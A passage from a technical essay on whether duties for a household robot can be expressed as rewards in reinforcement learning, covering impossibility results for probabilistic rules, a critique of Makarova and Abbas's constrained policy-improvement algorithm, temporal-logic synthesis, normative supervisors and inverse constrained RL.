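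A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must reach the goal within 20 steps and the state includes a clock, it only has to avoid states in which time has run out before it reached the goal. A reward exists for this rule because the rule only forbids entering bad states. Many household duties probably have an unstated deadline of this kind, since a family that wants medication taken "eventually" would not accept a year's delay.

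### Reaching a goal with probability at least one half

The third rule is "reach the goal with probability at least 0.5". A coin toss puts the robot in room x or room y, and in each it can choose g, which reaches the goal, or n, which doesn't. The mission reward is 8 for choosing n in x and 2 for choosing n in y.

| In x | In y | Chance of reaching the goal | Satisfies the rule? | Mission return |
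|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | g | 1 | yes | 0 |
| g | n | 0.5 | yes | 1 |
| n | g | 0.5 | yes | 4 |
| n | n | 0 | no | 5 |

The best feasible policy chooses n in x and g in y, and has a mission return of 4. If R_d rewards reaching the goal, only the first policy is optimal, and its mission return is 0.

No other choice of R_d makes exactly the three good policies optimal. A policy's expected utility is half the utility of what it does in x plus half the utility of what it does in y, so

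value(g, g) + value(n, n) = value(g, n) + value(n, g)

Suppose (g, n) and (n, g) are both optimal, with value V. Then the right-hand side is 2V. Neither term on the left can exceed V, so both must equal V. Therefore (n, n) is also optimal, even though it never reaches the goal.

The argument does not depend on steps, discounting or memory, so it also rules out a utility that assigns an arbitrary number to each whole history. Makarova and Abbas consider such utilities as a fallback for rules that no ordinary reward can express. The fallback fails for this rule, which has the same form as their first example of a PCTL statement, that the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a pit is at least 0.5.

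Whether R_d exists also depends on the exact threshold in the rule. If the threshold changes by 0.01, to 0.51, only (g, g) satisfies the rule, and a reward for reaching the goal fits it perfectly.

### Should a duty depend on what might have happened?

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, connects sets of acceptable policies to the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two options should not depend on what would have happened if chance had gone another way. The third rule breaks this axiom because, in room x, the robot may choose n if it would have chosen g in y, but must choose g if it would have chosen n in y.

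Someone who believes that duties come from values could reply that the rule is wrong, and that the lack of a matching utility is a reason to doubt the duty. If a resident in room x needs help, it seems odd that the robot may ignore her because it would have helped the resident in room y.

The reply is less convincing when the threshold is a budget. An engineer who permits a certain failure rate wants a very reliable part to make up for a less reliable one, and doesn't mind which part fails. Makarova and Abbas defend thresholds on these engineering grounds, so they can't easily dismiss the third rule as a mistake.

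### Checking a list of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the question for any list of acceptable policies in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which behaviour she wants and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward for each step. A list is expressible, in their main sense, if some reward gives every policy on it the same value from the starting state and every other policy a lower value.

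They prove that some lists are not expressible, and one of their examples has the same form as the second and third rules above. It has two states with two actions each, and any reward that makes three of the four policies optimal makes the fourth optimal too. In another example, the only good policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states, and any reward that makes both optimal also makes the other two optimal. They prove similar results for tasks in which Alice ranks policies or possible histories.

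Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists:

1. For each good policy, compute how often it visits each state and action, with discounting.
2. Do the same for each bad policy that differs from a good one in a single state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require equal returns for all the good policies, and a return at least ε lower for each of the bad policies from step 2.
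4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, output the rewards. Otherwise no reward expresses the list.

Comparing the good policies with their neighbours is enough because of the product property. If a more distant bad policy were also optimal, changing a good policy into it one state at a time would produce only optimal policies, and the first bad one along the way would be a neighbour of a good one. For the third rule, step 3 requires (g, g), (g, n) and (n, g) to have equal returns, which forces (n, n) to have that return too. The largest ε is 0, so the algorithm correctly reports that no reward exists.

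The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input includes the list of good policies. A rule that leaves two acceptable actions in each of 50 states has about 10¹⁵ good policies, too many to write out. The algorithm also needs rewards that can take any value, and Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with a finite set of reward values is NP-hard.

One experiment ran the algorithm on 200 random lists for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some lists were not expressible. The share of expressible lists fell as the good policies on a list differed more from each other.

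A short calculation suggests why. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies. If the agent visits every state, a list of two policies is expressible only if they differ in a single state, and any given policy differs in a single state from only 8 of the other 80. Two policies chosen at random are therefore expressible about one time in ten. But the rules people want are far from random. "Never enter the private room", for example, picks out a highly regular set of policies. The experiment therefore doesn't tell us how often R_d exists for a real duty.

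A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from the computed rewards. The agent moved on a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, both chose a direction that could not lead into it and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly found one of the two policies with the computed reward. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. This is a fair test of learning, but Alice had to know the acceptable policies completely before the algorithm could compute the reward.

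### Accepting policies that are nearly optimal

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which good policies may have different values as long as each has a higher value than every bad policy. Rewards can express many more lists under this requirement, including those for the second and third rules. With a reward of 1 for the goal, the good policies for the third rule have returns of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the bad one has a return of 0. A slack of 0.5 therefore admits exactly the good policies. For the second rule, a slack of 0.05 does the same.

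Adding slack makes the problem constrained and no longer strictly lexicographic. For the third rule, the constraint is just the probability threshold the designer started with.

One reward and one threshold are not always enough. If the third rule required a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, only (g, n) and (n, g) would satisfy it. Under any reward, the average of their returns equals the average for the two policies that violate the rule, so no single threshold can separate the two pairs.

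Miura shows that several rewards, each with its own threshold, can handle such cases. In one of his examples, the acceptable policies use each of two actions in exactly one state. He sets a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 8 on the discounted use of the second action. The two acceptable policies fall between these limits, while the other two fall outside them, since always using the action gives 10 and never using it gives 0. The rule with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 also needs a lower and an upper limit.

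He proves that this works for any list of deterministic policies, provided that no good policy has the same visit frequencies as a bad one. Deterministic policies are corners of the polytope of visit frequencies, so each threshold can cut off one bad corner without removing any good ones. In the worst case, the designer needs one threshold for each bad policy, and the number of bad policies could be enormous. A single threshold is enough if and only if no mixture of good policies has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of bad ones.

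Numerical rewards can therefore represent far more duties than a single R_d can. But they represent duties as limits the agent has to respect, not as a quantity it has to maximise. Miura's result therefore supports treating duties as constraints more than it supports the bi-level view.

### Rewards for environments that nobody knows yet

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities. A rule such as "medication follows breakfast" is supposed to apply in every household, and a single reward that expresses it in all of them is harder to find. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

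Skalse and Abate describe a type of duty for which this is usual. They call a task modal if it concerns what the agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any known environment, the designer can work out which states the agent could return from and penalise the others. But a reward that lists those states for one building will be wrong for another. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no real difference.

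Researchers have studied the same problem for Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which describes single runs with words such as "always" and "eventually" and has no operator for probability. The usual aim is to maximise the chance that a run satisfies the formula. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer can turn a formula into a reward without knowing the transition probabilities. They require every policy optimal for the reward to be optimal for the formula, but not the converse, which Makarova and Abbas assumed.

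Even this is impossible with discounted rewards for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal". In a version of their counterexample, a quick action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails permanently. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability 0.01 per step. The slow action is better for the formula because it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, the quick action is worth 0.99 and the slow one only about 0.08.

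A designer who knew these probabilities could penalise the quick action. But the same reward must also work when the waiting room has no exit and the quick action always succeeds, which makes the quick action the right one. As the chance of leaving the waiting room rises from 0 to a tiny positive number, the chance of eventually reaching the goal jumps from 0 to 1, but a discounted return hardly changes, so no fixed reward can reproduce this jump. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire past.

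Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof works for safety. A penalty for bad states was still enough in the first example above because the robot could avoid them with certainty. But when some risk is unavoidable, an agent with γ = 0.9 would rather enter a bad state for certain after 50 steps than take a 1% risk now.

Makarova and Abbas mention impossibility results for LTL and suspect that they extend to PCTL. The counterexample above does extend to PCTL, because "reach the goal with probability 1" is also a PCTL formula. When the quick action can fail, only the slow one satisfies this formula, but a fixed discounted reward will still favour the quick one if the waiting room is slow enough.

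Giving up discounting helps with some formulas. Alur and colleagues show that a long-run average reward, together with a small automaton that records whether the relevant event has happened, works for both reaching a goal and staying safe. A duty to keep checking on a resident forever is an "infinitely often" formula, and for these the method does not work in general if the automaton's only input is whether a check is taking place. A robot that checks more and more rarely still fulfils this duty, but its average reward can be as low as if it had stopped. Alur and colleagues leave open whether an automaton designed for the particular states of an environment could do better.

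*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) studies the translation to average rewards for a wider class of formulas. It also notes that a learner can't in general guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of samples, for either LTL or average rewards.

Another approach is to change the logic. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version of LTL in which delays count. This removes the sensitivity to tiny changes in probability, and in some cases they can translate a formula into a discounted reward with memory. But it also changes the rule, because "reach the goal, preferably soon" can favour a quick action when "eventually reach the goal" favours a slow one.

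### Does a deontic utility add anything?

Makarova and Abbas notice a circularity in their own account. If no reward for single steps fits a rule, the designer can try to assign a utility to each whole history. But there are infinitely many histories, so the designer needs a rule to decide which of them get a high utility. "Best" is then explained by "highest utility", which is itself explained by "best". They conclude that this seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary, which conflicts with the basic premise of stit logics that obligations derive from utilities.

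The rule about eventually reaching a goal fits their description well. Its utility is 1 for histories that reach the goal and 0 for the rest, which only restates the rule in numbers. The penalty for entering a bad state also restates its rule, but it is useful because any standard learning algorithm can maximise it. No utility on histories picks out the right policies for the rule with a threshold of 0.5, which is a worse problem than circularity. A designer could assign 1 to every policy that satisfies this rule and 0 to every other, but this would abandon the logic, because EAU calculates the value of an action from the values of histories.

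A utility does add something if it comes from a source other than the rule. Suppose a doctor can estimate the harm of taking the medication on an empty stomach and the harm of missing a dose. These estimates explain why medication should follow breakfast. They also determine what the robot should do when there is no food in the house, which the rule doesn't cover. EAU was meant to work in this direction, from values to duties.

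But the policies that minimise harm may not satisfy the family's rule. If breakfast is four hours late, giving the medication first might do less harm, according to the doctor's figures. The designer then has to decide whether the robot should follow the rule or minimise harm. If it should follow the rule, it can do so without R_d. If it should minimise harm, the rule was only a summary of good behaviour on ordinary mornings, and maximising the mission among all the policies that satisfy the rule would be the wrong problem to solve.

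## How can the mission be optimised when only the rule is known?

A designer who wants a robot to follow a rule can skip R_d and search for the best mission policy among those that satisfy the rule. Makarova and Abbas do this with an algorithm that starts from a feasible policy and improves it one state at a time. The designer must know the transition probabilities and the mission reward.

### The algorithm

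The algorithm handles rules of the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), where U stands for "until". Such a rule requires that, with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ becomes true. An example is "with probability at least 0.5, stay out of the pit until you reach the goal". If Φ is something that is always true, the rule just says "eventually reach the goal". The steps are:

1. Find the policy with the highest chance of satisfying the rule. If even this chance is below λ, no policy is feasible. Otherwise, start from this policy.
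2. Compute the mission value of the current policy.
3. For each state s, compute x(s), the probability that the current policy succeeds from there. It is 1 where success is certain and 0 where success is impossible. Elsewhere, x(s) is the average of x over the next states.
4. For each action a in s, compute Y(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a)·x(s′), the chance of success if the agent takes a once and then returns to the current policy.
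5. Keep the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ. If success from s is impossible, keep them all.
6. Among the actions kept, find the one with the highest mission value, and switch to it if that is an improvement.
7. Repeat until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Always taking the best action can leave the algorithm stuck, so Makarova and Abbas add random exploration. With probability ε, the algorithm picks a random action from those kept. When ε is above 0, it adopts the selected action even if the mission return falls, because a worse policy may lead to a better one later.

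Their theorem is that, when ε = 0, the algorithm converges to a feasible policy that is a local maximum, meaning that switching to another valid action in a single state cannot raise the mission return without breaking the rule. Every update keeps the policy feasible and raises its value, so no policy can recur. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the algorithm must stop, and when it does, no permitted action is better than the current one.

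### Two checks of the state-by-state test

The rule requires a success probability of λ from the starting state, but step 5 requires it from every state. Step 5 can therefore accept a switch that breaks the rule or reject one that the rule allows.

As an example of a bad switch, suppose the first move leads to state s or a dead end, each with probability 0.5, and λ is 0.5. In s, the robot can take a sure action, which always reaches the goal, or a risky one, which reaches it half the time and earns an extra mission reward of 1. A robot that takes the sure action succeeds with probability 0.5, so its policy is feasible. The risky action has Y = 0.5 in s, which passes the test, and it earns more, so the algorithm switches to it. The chance of success from the start then falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is below λ.

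This contradicts the first part of the proof, according to which the whole policy stays feasible if it passes the test in each state. No later step of the published algorithm checks the starting state. Makarova and Abbas did verify in their experiments that the final policy satisfied the formula. That check would reveal the error but would not produce a feasible policy.

The previous section's rule about rooms x and y, again with λ = 0.5, shows the opposite fault. The algorithm starts with the safest policy, which chooses g (reach the goal) in both rooms and has a mission return of 0. In either room, n (give up the goal) has Y = 0, so it fails the test and the algorithm stops immediately. But the rule allows the robot to give up the goal in one of the rooms, which would raise the mission return to 1 if that room is y and to 4 if it is x.

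What this means for the theorem depends on the word "valid". If a valid action is one that leaves the policy feasible, the theorem is false here, because a single valid switch improves on the final policy. If it is one that passes step 5, the final policy does count as a local maximum, but only because the test has removed the better choices. Exploration doesn't help either, since the random choice is also limited to actions that pass. In this example the algorithm never visits the best policy, although Makarova and Abbas write that with ε above 0 it eventually visits a global maximum with probability 1. (They add that the result has little practical use, because it amounts to little more than brute force.)

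A simple fix is to recompute the probability of success from the starting state before accepting a switch, and to reject the switch if that probability is below λ. This requires solving one more system of linear equations for each candidate action. In the first example, the recomputed probability is 0.25, so the check rejects the risky action. In the second, the check lets the robot choose n in one room but not in both.

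With this repair, the proof works, and the remaining local optima are real. For example, if the algorithm starts with room y, it switches to n there and gets a mission return of 1. It then can't switch to n in x, because the robot would never reach the goal. To get the return of 4, it must first go back to g in y, which lowers the return to 0. Random exploration is useful for making such moves.

### The experiments

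Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small problems. They also listed all deterministic policies to find the true best one.

| Problem | Rule | Best mission return | Result with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach s3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | best policy after 4 steps |
| Four states | reach s2 without visiting s3 first, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | best policy after 8 steps |
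| Six states | reach s2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | local optimum of 26.03 after 12 steps |
| Six states | reach s2 or s3 without entering the hazard s1, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum after 13 steps |

Each step considers one state. In the first test, the return rose from 69.98 to 70.39 and then 71.05. The final policy reached s3 with probability 1, far above the required 0.4, so this test gives little evidence of how the algorithm behaves when the rule and the mission conflict. All the runs took less than 0.2 seconds.

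The six-state problem is more informative. It is a teaching example in which a robot moves on a 3 × 2 grid. PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, includes a version of it. Slides from the University of Oxford (2015) contain an older version, in which one action has different probabilities. With the older version and a discount factor of 0.9, we can reproduce the best returns in the table and the local optimum of 26.03.

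The robot earns 3 per step in s2 and 20 per step in s3, and it cannot leave either state. Under the best policy for the third rule, the robot goes east to s1 and then south, which leads to s2 or s4 with equal probability. From s4 it goes west until it reaches s3. It therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0.5 and otherwise collects the larger reward. The algorithm stopped at a policy that sends the robot straight to s2, where it stays.

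To find the better policy, the algorithm must change the action in s4 from east to west. A robot that always goes west from s4 never reaches s2, so a test that requires 0.3 from s4 rules out the change, even though the rule applies only to the start. This is the same fault as with rooms x and y, and because of it the algorithm misses about two thirds of the achievable return.

Step 5 as published, though, would not reject the switch to going west. Going west leaves the robot in s4 with probability 0.4, and step 4 assumes that it then returns to the old policy, which always reaches s2, so Y is 0.4 and the switch passes. But after the switch the robot goes west every time, and its chance of reaching s2 from s4 is 0. This is the same mistake as assuming that a robot that waits now will set off later. Here the mistake does no harm, and following the published steps by hand leads to the best return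 of 78.71. The reported run stopped at 26.03, so the program probably used a different test from the one in the paper.

For the fourth rule, Makarova and Abbas ran the algorithm 100 times at each of several values of ε. The best result was at ε = 0.4, where 42 of the 100 runs found the global optimum. They conclude that controlled exploration is essential. But the grid has only 16 deterministic policies, and six of them satisfy this rule. Two of the six are tied for best because they differ only in a state the robot never visits, so picking one of the six at random would succeed a third of the time.

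It is also unclear where the local optimum for this rule comes from. From any of the six feasible policies, switching to west in s4 and then to south in s1 leads to the best return, and each switch raises the return measured from the start unless the policy already takes that action. The experiments confirm that the program can find good policies in tiny problems, but they are weak evidence about how much exploration helps.

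### Why the problem is hard

A better search could avoid some local optima, but no fast algorithm is likely to find the best deterministic policy in every case. Suppose there are many rooms instead of two, each with its own probability and its own mission reward for giving up the goal. The robot must collect as much mission reward as possible by giving up the goal in some of the rooms, whose probabilities can add up to at most 1 − λ. This is the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think there is none.

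In that example, finding a feasible policy is easy because the robot can choose g everywhere. With more complicated PCTL formulas, it is hard. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) collects the known results. For deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, deciding whether any satisfies a PCTL formula is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed policy quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly.

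Makarova and Abbas suggest handling complex formulas with a standard technique that first labels each state with the smaller formulas it satisfies. This is straightforward when the policy is fixed. But while the algorithm is still choosing the policy, a label that contains a probability may change with that choice, and one policy must satisfy all parts of the formula at once.

The safest policy can break the rule, as an example from Ohlmann and colleagues shows. The rule is that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent always remains in states from which its chance of avoiding a hazard is at least 7/12. One action leads half the time to a safe state and half the time to a state where that chance is only 1/2. It avoids the hazard with probability 3/4 overall, but it breaks the rule because half of its runs enter a state that is too risky. Another action avoids the hazard with probability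 only 2/3, but it satisfies the rule because its outcome is decided immediately and two thirds of runs never enter such a state. An algorithm that starts from the safest policy would therefore start from an infeasible one.

### What randomisation and memory change

The knapsack problem becomes easy if the robot may randomise, because the robot can then give up the goal in only some of the runs that pass through a room. It starts with the room that offers the most mission reward per unit of probability and continues until it has used up the permitted failures. With rooms x and y and a threshold of 0.4, the best deterministic policy still gives up the goal only in x, for a return of 4. A randomised policy can also give up the goal in y one time in five, which gives a return of 4.2 and a 0.4 probability of reaching the goal.

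Memory can matter much more. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a workshop and must eventually visit a resident, after which it earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. A deterministic policy without memory can only go to the resident immediately and earn nothing, or work forever and break the rule. A robot that counts its steps can work for 20 steps and then go, which earns about 8.8. A robot without memory that leaves the workshop with probability 0.01 at each step also visits the resident with probability 1, and earns about 9.1.

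Both robots can always do better by leaving later. Their returns approach 10 but never reach it, so there is no best policy. Makarova and Abbas avoid this problem by considering only deterministic policies without memory, of which there are finitely many. In this example, that restriction loses the entire mission return.

More general policies can also make the theory harder. For randomised policies without memory, Ohlmann and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs only a polynomial amount of computer memory, though it may take a very long time. For policies that may depend on the whole past, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if a PCTL formula is achievable. The question is undecidable for some slightly richer logics, such as one that allows weighted sums of probabilities. But if the rule only limits the probability of each hazard in a list, allowing randomisation and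 memory makes the problem solvable in polynomial time by linear programming.

### Carrying the required probability along

Letting the required probability change as the agent moves repairs the state-by-state test without checking the start each time. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) adds to the state the minimum probability with which the agent must satisfy the rule from that point on. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a required probability for each possible next state. Each of these must be achievable, and their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, must be at least the current requirement.

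Letting the requirement vary between states removes both faults of the fixed threshold. Suppose that choosing n in room x or y leads to a bad state, and that the requirement at the start is to avoid bad states with probability at least 0.5. The agent can set the requirement to 0 in x and 1 in y, since these average 0.5. It may then choose n in x, must choose g in y, and earns the best return of 4. In the example with a dead end, the only requirement achievable at the dead end is 0, so the requirement in s must be 1. The risky action achieves only 0.5, so it is no longer available.

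Every policy in the enlarged problem satisfies the rule, so the agent can maximise the mission reward there without further constraints. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged problem is as good as any policy that satisfies the rule in the original one, including randomised policies with memory. The agent is also guaranteed to satisfy the rule during training, because it can choose only permitted combinations even while it explores. Lexicographic Q-learning, by contrast, has to try every action repeatedly.

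The method works only for a part of PCTL that the group calls Continuing PCTL. It can express rules about avoiding things, including nested ones like the rule with 7/12, but not "eventually reach the goal". This restriction makes sense because a robot that must reach a goal with probability 1 could keep passing the requirement on to the next step and never reach the goal. If the rule is to stay safe, the robot should pass it on forever. The method therefore can't handle Makarova and Abbas's rules about reaching a goal unless the designer adds a deadline, so that missing the goal becomes a bad state to avoid.

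Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in four environments, including a Pac-Man maze that had over 100,000 states even without the coins. The rule required that, with probability at least q, the agent always stay in states from which it could remain safe forever with probability at least 0.6. They suggest that, in practice, a human might take over in any other state. They trained the agent using PPO, with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9.

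These problems are much larger than a six-state grid. The safety guarantee holds however well PPO learns, but the claim of optimality depends on PPO finding the best policy, which it may not do. The reported rewards come from only three training runs per environment (five for the large maze) and aren't compared with the true optimum or another algorithm. The agent must also know the transition probabilities that matter for safety so that it can work out which requirements are achievable.

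### Rules about whole runs

Other methods handle ω-regular constraints, which are conditions on a single endless run that an automaton can check by reading it step by step. They include every condition that LTL can express, such as "check on the resident again and again, forever". The automaton for this rule enters a special state at each check, and the run satisfies the rule if the automaton enters that state infinitely often.

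The planner combines the agent's state with the automaton's state, much as a restraining bolt does. It then looks for groups of combined states in which the agent can stay forever and keep returning to the special states. To satisfy the rule with probability 1, the agent must be certain to end up in such a group. The planner maximises the reward subject to this requirement, so it needs no reward for following the rule.

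As with the robot in the workshop, there may be no best policy, because a robot that earns its reward elsewhere can always gain a little by delaying its next check. But an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a policy that satisfies the rule with probability 1 and earns a return within any chosen margin of the upper limit for such policies. The designer can also convert the problem into an ordinary reward problem and train PPO on it. The new reward is used only to find a good policy, so its optimal policies don't have to match the set of feasible ones.

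Stating the duty as a separate constraint also gives a different result from putting everything into one formula. Suppose a cautious route delivers a parcel 60% of the time and never enters a private room, while a bold route delivers it 70% of the time and enters the private room the other 30%. Maximising the probability of "deliver the parcel and never enter the private room" selects the bold route, which meets both conditions 70% of the time. If the designer instead requires the robot to stay out of the room with probability 1 and then maximises deliveries, the robot takes the cautious route.

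*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) describes a tool that combines LTL rules with limits on long-run average rewards and on how often the agent visits particular states. In one example, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid earns a reward for each visit to either of two fires, and the computed policy eventually settles into one of two cycles. A limit on how often the agent visits a state may then hold on average over many runs but not in either cycle. A family that wants its household robot in the kitchen for at most a tenth of the day would not be satisfied with a policy that keeps the robot there all day in one household out of ten.

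ω-regular rules and PCTL suit different duties. An ω-regular rule can describe a complicated order of events in a single run, such as the order of shower, breakfast and medication. The designer can require it to hold with a certain probability, but can't put a further probability inside it, as in the rule that a human should take over whenever the chance of staying safe drops below 0.6.

### Numerical limits

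A designer who can express the rule as limits on how often something happens may not need logic. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, let a designer limit how often an agent visits a state or takes an action, and also limit the costs of particular transitions. Their algorithm learns a correction to the mission reward for each limit while the agent trains. This extends the multiplier method, in which a single learned number sets the weight of the first reward.

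Unlike the methods above, the algorithm learns from samples, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. If the state records whether the person has eaten, the designer can set a limit of 0 on giving the reminder too early. But the visit frequencies are discounted, so a limit above 0 does not correspond to a PCTL threshold. With γ = 0.9, a single visit to a private room at step 20 counts about an eighth as much as a visit at the start, whereas PCTL counts either visit as a full breach.

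### Checking each action as the robot acts

All these methods take the rule into account when choosing a policy. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, instead leave the trained policy unchanged and add a program they call a normative supervisor. Before each action, a theorem prover works out which actions the norms allow in the current situation. If the policy selects a forbidden action, the supervisor replaces it.

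The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. This suits household rules, which usually have exceptions. A designer could write that the robot must not give the reminder before breakfast, and add a second rule that blocks this conclusion on fasting days. If two norms conflict, the higher-ranked one applies. The designer can also write norms that apply only after another norm has been broken. If no action complies with the norms, the supervisor selects the least bad one.

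Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in Pac-Man with the "vegan" and "vegetarian" norms, among others. The supervisor recorded each breach and its circumstances, and they used these records to write further norms. Designers can change the norms without retraining the agent, which they couldn't do if the norms were penalties in the reward. They can also see from the records which rule led to each correction, which they can't see from a learned policy.

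The main weakness is that the supervisor checks one action at a time, so it may allow a compliant action that leads to a state in which every action breaches a norm. Neufeld and colleagues compare it with a safety shield, which a designer computes in advance to stop the agent from entering unsafe states. The supervisor checks compliance only when the agent is about to act, which is why its norms can change during operation. It also cannot divide a permitted chance of failure between two rooms, because its norms contain no probabilities.

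Even when the supervisor prevents every breach, the robot's mission return can fall. In hall A, a robot trained on the mission reward alone goes left, which no norm forbids, and the supervisor then blocks the private room in B. The robot gets a mission return of 2.7 instead of 6.4. It also gets 2.7 when a programmer applies the lists of allowed actions only as the robot acts. If the robot trains with the supervisor switched on, it can learn to go right.

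## Can the missing reward be inferred from behaviour?

Planning with a written rule requires somebody who can write the rule. A family that can't say what "on most days" means may still employ a carer who makes the right choice every morning. Given demonstrations of behaviour like hers, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. The carer pursues a task as well as respecting her duties, but the designer wants only the reward for the duties, which she ranks first. Strict priority uses only the lists o(s), so the designer needs to learn only which actions her duties permit in each state.

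### What one person's choice reveals

Suppose a person crosses the robot's hall every morning with the same mission rewards as the robot. She always goes right and finishes properly, for a mission return of 6.4. The designer knows the mission column but not the duty column. Several explanations fit:

- She ranks duty first, and her duties rule out the shortcut and the private room.
- She has the same duties but weighs them against the mission, with a weight above 12.9.
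- She thinks it wrong to take the shortcut, and wrong to go left at all, perhaps because she regards the whole of room B as private.

These people would behave differently in other situations. If cutting through the private room earned a million, someone with a weight of 13 would do it. If finishing properly in B earned 10 instead of 3, going left would return 9. Someone who ranks duty first would then go left, while someone who thinks going left is wrong would still go right. A robot that learned only "don't go left and don't take the shortcut" would cut through the private room if it were ever in B.

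A person's behaviour reveals a duty only where following it means giving up reward. The private room (18) and the shortcut (10) both earn more than 6.4, so if she wants mission reward, something must be holding her back from each. Going left and finishing properly earns only 2.7. She would reject it whether or not it was permitted, so the designer can't tell from her choice whether it is.

### Rewards with the same optimal policies

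Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment. A reward R′ shares its optimal policies with R if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

R′(s, a) + γ·E[ Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R. Here Ψ is the optimal value function of R′. This gives a recipe for inventing alternatives. Choose any values for Ψ, give each optimal action the reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything lower.

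For the hall, take Ψ(A) = 5, Ψ(B) = 2 and Ψ(C) = −1:

| State | Action | Duty reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go left | 0 | 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2 |
| A | go right | 0 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 |
| A | take a shortcut | −1 | 4.9 |
| B | finish properly | 0 | 2 |
| B | cut through a private room | −1 | 1.9 |
| C | finish properly | 0 | −1 |

The alternative rewards the robot for entering the private room and penalises it for finishing properly in C, so it doesn't look like a duty. Yet it gives the same lists of optimal actions, and the designer could use it in this hall without harm.

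The theorem describes what an observer can learn from someone who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A person with a mission doesn't do that, because she uses the mission to break ties. The observer learns only that "right" is among the optimal actions in A and "finish properly" is among those in C. She never enters room B, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward there can vary almost freely, as long as it doesn't make going there more attractive than what she did.

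The frequency of a demonstrator's mistakes can reveal the size of a penalty, which perfect behaviour never does. Many IRL methods assume a "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator, who picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β·A), where A is the action's value minus the best value in that state and β measures how careful she is. If β is 3 and only the duty reward matters, someone in B cuts through the private room on 4.7% of visits when the penalty is 1, but on only 0.25% when it is 2.

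Even with unlimited data from such a person, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping, which adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state and leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. But these results depend on the assumed form of the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that people's demonstrations rarely fit that form perfectly. A carer's lapses probably also depend on her mission, since she is more likely to cut through a private room when she is late.

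### Learning the constraint when the task reward is known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from the same position as Makarova and Abbas's designer. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the task reward as given and look for the states, actions or features that the demonstrator must be avoiding. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general procedure as a loop:

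1. Find the best policy for the task that respects the constraints inferred so far.
2. Compare it with the demonstrations, and add a constraint that the policy breaks and the demonstrator does not.
3. Repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats the second step as an adversary's move. The adversary picks the cost function c that best separates the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which builds on that method, writes this as maximising J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where π is the learner's policy and π_E the demonstrator's.

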